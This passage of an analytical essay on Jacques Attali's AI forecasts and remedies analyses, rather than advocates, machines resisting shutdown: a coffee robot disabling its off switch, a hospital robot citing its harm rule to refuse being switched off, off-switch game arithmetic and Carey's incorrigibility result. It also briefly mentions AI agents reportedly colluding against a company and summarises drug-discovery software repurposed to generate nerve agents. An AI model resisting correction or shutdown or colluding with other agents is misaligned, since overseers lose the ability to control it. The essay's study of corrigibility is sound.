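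This is one of Attali's better forecasts. According to METR, these agents joined forces against an outside company little more than three years after the column, although they did not turn on humanity.

### How Attali's tone changed

Attali was much calmer in 2017. According to Campus's summary, he thought the risks of AI were real but overestimated, provided that people could always unplug the system. He saw the loss of repetitive jobs as more an opportunity than a threat, because it would move people into more interesting work. He cited a Hong Kong company that had put a robot on its board as an example of useful expertise.

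But the interview took place around the same event as the lecture about machines that might kill to survive. Attali already believed in the danger in 2017, and afterwards he mainly changed his view of how soon it would arrive.

Attali gave a numerical reason for his calm. He told Campus that AI had the computing power of a few thousand neurons, while the brain had a billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. His figure for the brain's neurons is far too low. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the human brain has about 86 billion. Attali's numbers would give each neuron a million synapses, about a hundred times too many, so he may have misspoken or the magazine may have misheard him. The correct neuron figure would have strengthened his argument.

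Attali's "few thousand neurons" for AI may have been roughly right. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) needed a network of roughly 1,000 artificial units to imitate one neuron from the cortex. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had about 4.7 million units in the layers that hold most of its parameters, equivalent at that ratio to fewer than 5,000 real neurons. Yet GPT-3 could write passable essays, so Attali's comparison was a very poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do.

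His other reason was that machines were limited to cause and effect, while the brain constantly anticipates what comes next. This reason has held up less well, because developers train language models to anticipate by having them predict the next word. At about the same time, the computer scientist Judea Pearl was making nearly the opposite complaint, that learning systems find correlations but do not understand causes.

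Attali's tone had changed by 31 March 2023, when *Les Echos* published the column. He had just tried GPT-4. He found such programs neither creative nor really useful yet, but called the dangers "much more imminent than we think". He now expected progress to "proletarianise" highly skilled work. In 2017 he had approved of a robot in the boardroom, but in the column he imagined software sending orders from a leader's mailbox.

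Attali did not become steadily more alarmed after that. In the hammer essay, he called AI merely the latest stage of a technical evolution more than a century old and said it would remain unable to predict major disruptions. By 2026 he was writing that AI "is replacing the brain". He also wrote that "AI seems out of control" in the opening of another essay that year, "A Churchillian moment", though in a list of reasons why everything can seem lost.

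In 2017, Attali considered inequality and climate change more urgent than AI and robots. Progress in AI has not refuted that view, since better machines do not cool the climate. But he now thinks AI and robots could worsen both problems. In one of the futures in his 2026 essay, a few owners of autonomous systems face a majority with nothing left to sell, while artificialisation multiplies ecological disasters.

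## What Attali says would keep the future in human hands

Jacques Attali's 2026 essay describes three possible futures. In "rampant polarization", society is split between a few owners and a majority with nothing to sell. In "consent to servitude", machines take over so many tasks that everybody lives in comfort and gradually loses any sense of purpose. Attali hopes for the third, "augmented democracy", in which people share the machines' output fairly and have time for love, politics, spirituality and creative work.

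| Future | Who decides | Who owns the machines | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to servitude | In effect the machines, because people stop steering | Attali does not say | Live in comfort without much purpose |
| Rampant polarisation | The owners, while they can hold off revolt | Very few people | Most have no work and fight over wealth |
| Augmented democracy | Citizens | Ownership is shared | Work much less and take part in politics and culture |

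No machine revolts in any of these futures, so making robots obedient would prevent neither servitude nor polarisation.

Attali compares people under servitude to aristocrats, who could be idle because they owned land and collected rent. For everyone to live like that, somebody has to give everyone a share of what the machines produce. Servitude therefore already includes much of the redistribution that Attali prescribes for augmented democracy, and the main difference between them is whether people still make the decisions.

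The column Meyer posted in December describes a mixture of servitude and polarisation. Attali expects 90 percent of his billion humanoids to work in industry and commerce, so companies would presumably own most of them. The rich would still travel and have real services, while everyone else would live the same adventures virtually. He thinks American companies are promoting this way of life for profit, and the Chinese Communist Party partly to keep people too occupied to revolt. This seems more stable than the violent polarisation in the essay, and arguably worse, because an entertained majority has less reason to demand a share.

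Attali exaggerates when he writes that most people will have "nothing left to offer" employers. Suppose a robot can clean an office as well as a person for €2 an hour. An employer might still hire the person, but for no more than €2 an hour. People would still have work to offer, but not at a wage they could live on. Zeitoun (2018), in *A World Without Work*, asked the economist Gilles Saint-Paul to describe six futures in which cheap robots outcompete people. Those futures were set about 150 years ahead, whereas Attali expects robots to be able to do most human tasks by 2050.

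### Rules inside the machines

Attali's oldest remedy for dangerous AI is to build rules into it. In his 2017 interview with Campus, he suggested the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots:

1. A robot must not harm a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless this would break the rule against harm.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this would break either of the other rules.

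In his lecture that year, he called the laws a good basis but not precise enough, according to Digital Watch. He added that people must always be able to shut AI down and must make sure it never acquires a survival instinct.

These additions conflict with the laws. The rule of self-protection is a survival instinct, though a weak one, since an order to shut down overrides it. The rule against harm conflicts more seriously. Suppose a technician tells a hospital robot to switch off while it is watching a patient who might stop breathing. Obeying could let the patient come to harm, so the robot must refuse. Someone is nearly always in danger, so a sufficiently capable robot that applied the law literally could nearly always find a reason to stay on.

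Attali's own example, a machine that destroys nature to serve humanity, shows a different failure. Suppose a government puts a machine in charge of preventing famine, and it calculates that clearing a rainforest for crops would save a million lives in ten years. The rule against harm forbids letting those people starve, but it also forbids clearing the forest if the loss of rainfall would kill other people later. Asimov's laws give no way to weigh nearly certain deaths now against uncertain deaths in 50 years, so the outcome depends on the weighting the designers added. If they told the machine to look only ten years ahead, it will clear the forest and detect no violation.

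Asimov knew that his laws could fail, and many of his stories are about how they do. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury is sent to fetch selenium but runs in circles around the pool, because the order was casually worded and its force exactly balances the danger to the robot.

The rule against harm also conflicts with Attali's remark in the 2017 lecture that replacing soldiers with robots seemed beneficial, because an armed drone breaks the rule whenever it is used to attack people. He can hold both positions only if the rule protects some people and not others. In his 2023 column, he proposed a charter that would forbid AI systems to harm "their human authors", which, taken literally, would leave everyone else unprotected.

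Rules can be useful even when they are incomplete. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a long document of principles that it calls a constitution, and the models interpret it using everything else they have learned. That makes disasters caused by following rules too literally less likely. But people then depend on the machine's judgement, which is a good reason to want an off switch as well.

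### The off switch

The coffee robot in Russell's example disables its off switch because it is certain that only delivering coffee matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, offers a possible solution. It shows that a robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if its goal is to achieve what a person wants but it is unsure what that is.

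The robot in the game can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to allow the plan or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person always allows a good plan and stops a bad one.

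So the robot waits. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either the average of U or zero. Such a robot treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that the plan is bad.

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5. If it is completely sure, both are worth 10, and it no longer has any reason to protect the switch.

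People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p in the original example, so it is better than acting only if p is below 40 percent. For the robot that is 95 percent sure, the limit is 5 percent. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if it expects the person to make fewer mistakes than it would. This is awkward for Attali, who expects AI to keep getting better at prediction, because a machine has less reason to accept correction from people as its judgement improves.

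In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) found another weakness. If programmers make a mistake when they describe what people might want, the robot can be wrong and still have no reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on much less, such as one small component that engineers have checked. This is closer to what Attali asked for, since a plug should work whatever the machine has concluded about what people want.

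A machine can be very hard to switch off even if it never resists. If hospitals, banks and power grids depend on it, a shutdown will hurt people, and after the machine has done the work for a few decades, nobody may remember how. A permanent means of unplugging the system therefore also requires trained staff, spare equipment and regular practice in managing without it.

### Choosing what AI is for

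An obedient machine can still do harm if its owner wants it to. In the hammer essay, Attali therefore proposes checking in each case whether an AI serves the "economy of life" or the "economy of death". An AI serves life if it helps to cure people, teach them, manage scarce water or make democracy work better. It serves death if it helps to extract more coal and oil, or to design more addictive drugs, foods and games. He repeated the distinction in a June 2024 speech, summarised by Artefact, the consultancy that hosted it.

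Attali (2022), in *A war economy at the service of an economy of life*, gives the fullest list of what belongs to the economies of life and death. The economy of life includes health, food, education, research, clean energy, culture, democracy, defence, security, logistics and trade. The economy of death includes every activity that needs fossil fuels, among them cars, plastics, fashion and tourism, along with artificial sugars and other drugs. He says the economy of death makes up most of what markets produce today.

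The list has strange results. Attali suggests that the whole car industry could switch to making weapons, which would move its factories from the economy of death to the economy of life. He had a serious reason, since he expected European armies to run short of ammunition soon, especially if they kept supplying Ukraine. But an invader could use the same shells, so a product's sector doesn't determine whether it protects life.

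AI for drug design is an even harder case. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues (2022) described changing their company's drug-discovery software, which normally penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic, so that it rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new ones that it predicted would be even deadlier. The researchers did not make any of them.

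Attali's test cannot put this software in either economy, because the same program serves both. The test works better when applied to each use. A regulator could allow the search for medicines, forbid the search for poisons, and require chemical suppliers to check who is ordering the ingredients. Attali also wants "transparency at every stage", but publishing the toxic molecules would help poisoners, so transparency here has to mean showing records to qualified inspectors.

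Even a successful medicine can serve both economies. In the hammer essay, Attali names painkillers among the few great technologies whose harmful uses are hard to imagine. (The English translation has "clever uses", which makes no sense there.) But opioid painkillers were already notorious for causing addiction when he wrote the essay, and opioid overdoses have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. An AI that designed a stronger opioid could spare cancer patients terrible pain and also create new addicts. Which effect was larger would depend on doctors, prices and advertising, so nobody could predict it from the molecule alone.

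The test is still useful because it makes people ask what a system is for, which is easy to overlook when arguing about how intelligent it is. The European Union's AI Act also regulates many systems according to their use. It bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, and these bans would rule out parts of the behavioural monitoring that Attali has feared since 1981.

Attali wants "competent checks and balances" rather than leaving the choice to the companies that build AI, to investors or to "Panglossian technologists" (Pangloss is the foolish optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*). But in 2022 he predicted that the largest companies would very soon escape the control of states. If he is right, those checks will have no power over them. He noted that China's leaders had managed to control their technology companies, which suggests that states can still do it when they want to.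 Democracies have to find a way to do this without also giving the government control over everyone else.

### Sharing the machines' output

In 2006, Attali expected civic networks, charities, microcredit and socially responsible companies to build hyperdemocracy after the world market and a world war had run their course. Augmented democracy relies much more on public authority, and he wants it to start at once. It would tax the gains from automation, give people a stake in the machines, pay everyone a basic income and cut working hours drastically. In 2017 he had thought that large-scale continuing education could prevent mass unemployment. Asked then about taxing robots, he preferred to tax the people who profit from them. This is sensible because officials would not have to decide whether a piece of software is a robot.

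At today's level of output, a basic income of €1,000 a month for each of France's roughly 55 million adults would cost €660 billion a year, about 22 percent of GDP and about half of what the state now collects in taxes and social contributions. If robots doubled output, the same payment would take only 11 percent of GDP. But much of the new income would go to the owners of machines, who can move their profits abroad more easily than workers can move their wages. Attali therefore argued in 2022 that tax policy can be truly effective only if it applies worldwide.

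Money alone would prevent polarisation but not servitude. People who receive a basic income but have no say over the machines would closely resemble the idle aristocrats Attali warns about. Shared ownership could do more, but only if the shares carry votes and people use them. Pension funds already give millions of people a stake in large companies, but most of them have no influence over those companies.

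None of these measures would stop companies from manufacturing people. Attali comes closest to a remedy in the 2022 article, where he warns that humanity could become "an artefact produced by artefacts". He wants clear limits on what people may trade, a part of the living world that nobody may touch, and some way to give future generations a say. Europe already has limits of this kind. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine forbids making money from the human body as such and making changes to the genome that are meant to pass to descendants. A 1998 protocol bans human cloning. Both treaties bind only the countries that have ratified them, and Germany and the United Kingdom have not ratified the convention.

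Attali's emphasis on education matters most for preventing servitude. He said in the 2017 lecture that human intelligence is badly underdeveloped, and that people's combined computing power ought to exceed that of any machine. He counted creativity, adventurousness, transgression and altruism as forms of intelligence, and thought the intelligence of love might be the best. HEC Paris' *The 3 Major Threats of The Next 50 Years*, a summary of one of his talks, also includes his warnings that billions of young people may lack a good education and that screen addiction damages their attention. He wants education to be continuous and personalised.

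He seems to expect AI to help, since he wrote in 2026 that AI tutors already outperform traditional teaching in some areas. The evidence is mixed. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with the company's AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. But *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. Tutors that do students' thinking for them would make servitude more likely.

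### What governments have agreed so far

Attali told Campus in 2017 that a planned charter on the rights of living things could include rules for AI, which some kind of international police would have to enforce. In the same interview, he urged Europe to create its own version of DARPA, the American military research agency, to catch up with the United States and China. Each of those powers can also cite competition as a reason to speed up, which makes a common charter harder to agree on. Attali does not explain who would control a police force powerful enough to overrule Washington and Beijing.

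By 2026 Attali was calling for regulation of companies more powerful than most states, and for world governance of AI, neuroscience and robotics. Three initiatives from that autumn show how much progress governments have made toward this.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This is a step towards competent checks, though an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

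The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November looks more like Attali's charter. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

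On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to Attali's position when he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported this in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. It is only an appeal, but the framework would apply worldwide and include checks on compliance.

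The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it applies only to states that ratify it and excludes national defence, so it would not cover the killer robots Attali describes. Neither the treaty nor the three initiatives would distribute ownership of the machines or provide a basic income.

Attali doubts that governments will do what he asks. In 2017 he said that hardly anyone could yet impose rules on AI companies, but that it was not too late. In 2023, after proposing his global charter, he wrote, "Naturally, we will not do this." He pointed out that the world had not done so effectively for taxation, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering either. He ends his 2026 essay by saying that a "blind, narcissistic, and divided" world makes augmented democracy hard to imagine.

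Attali's examples are less discouraging than he suggests. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, though American multinationals later won an exemption from much of it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. But governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and Guterres has asked for a framework on AI within a year.
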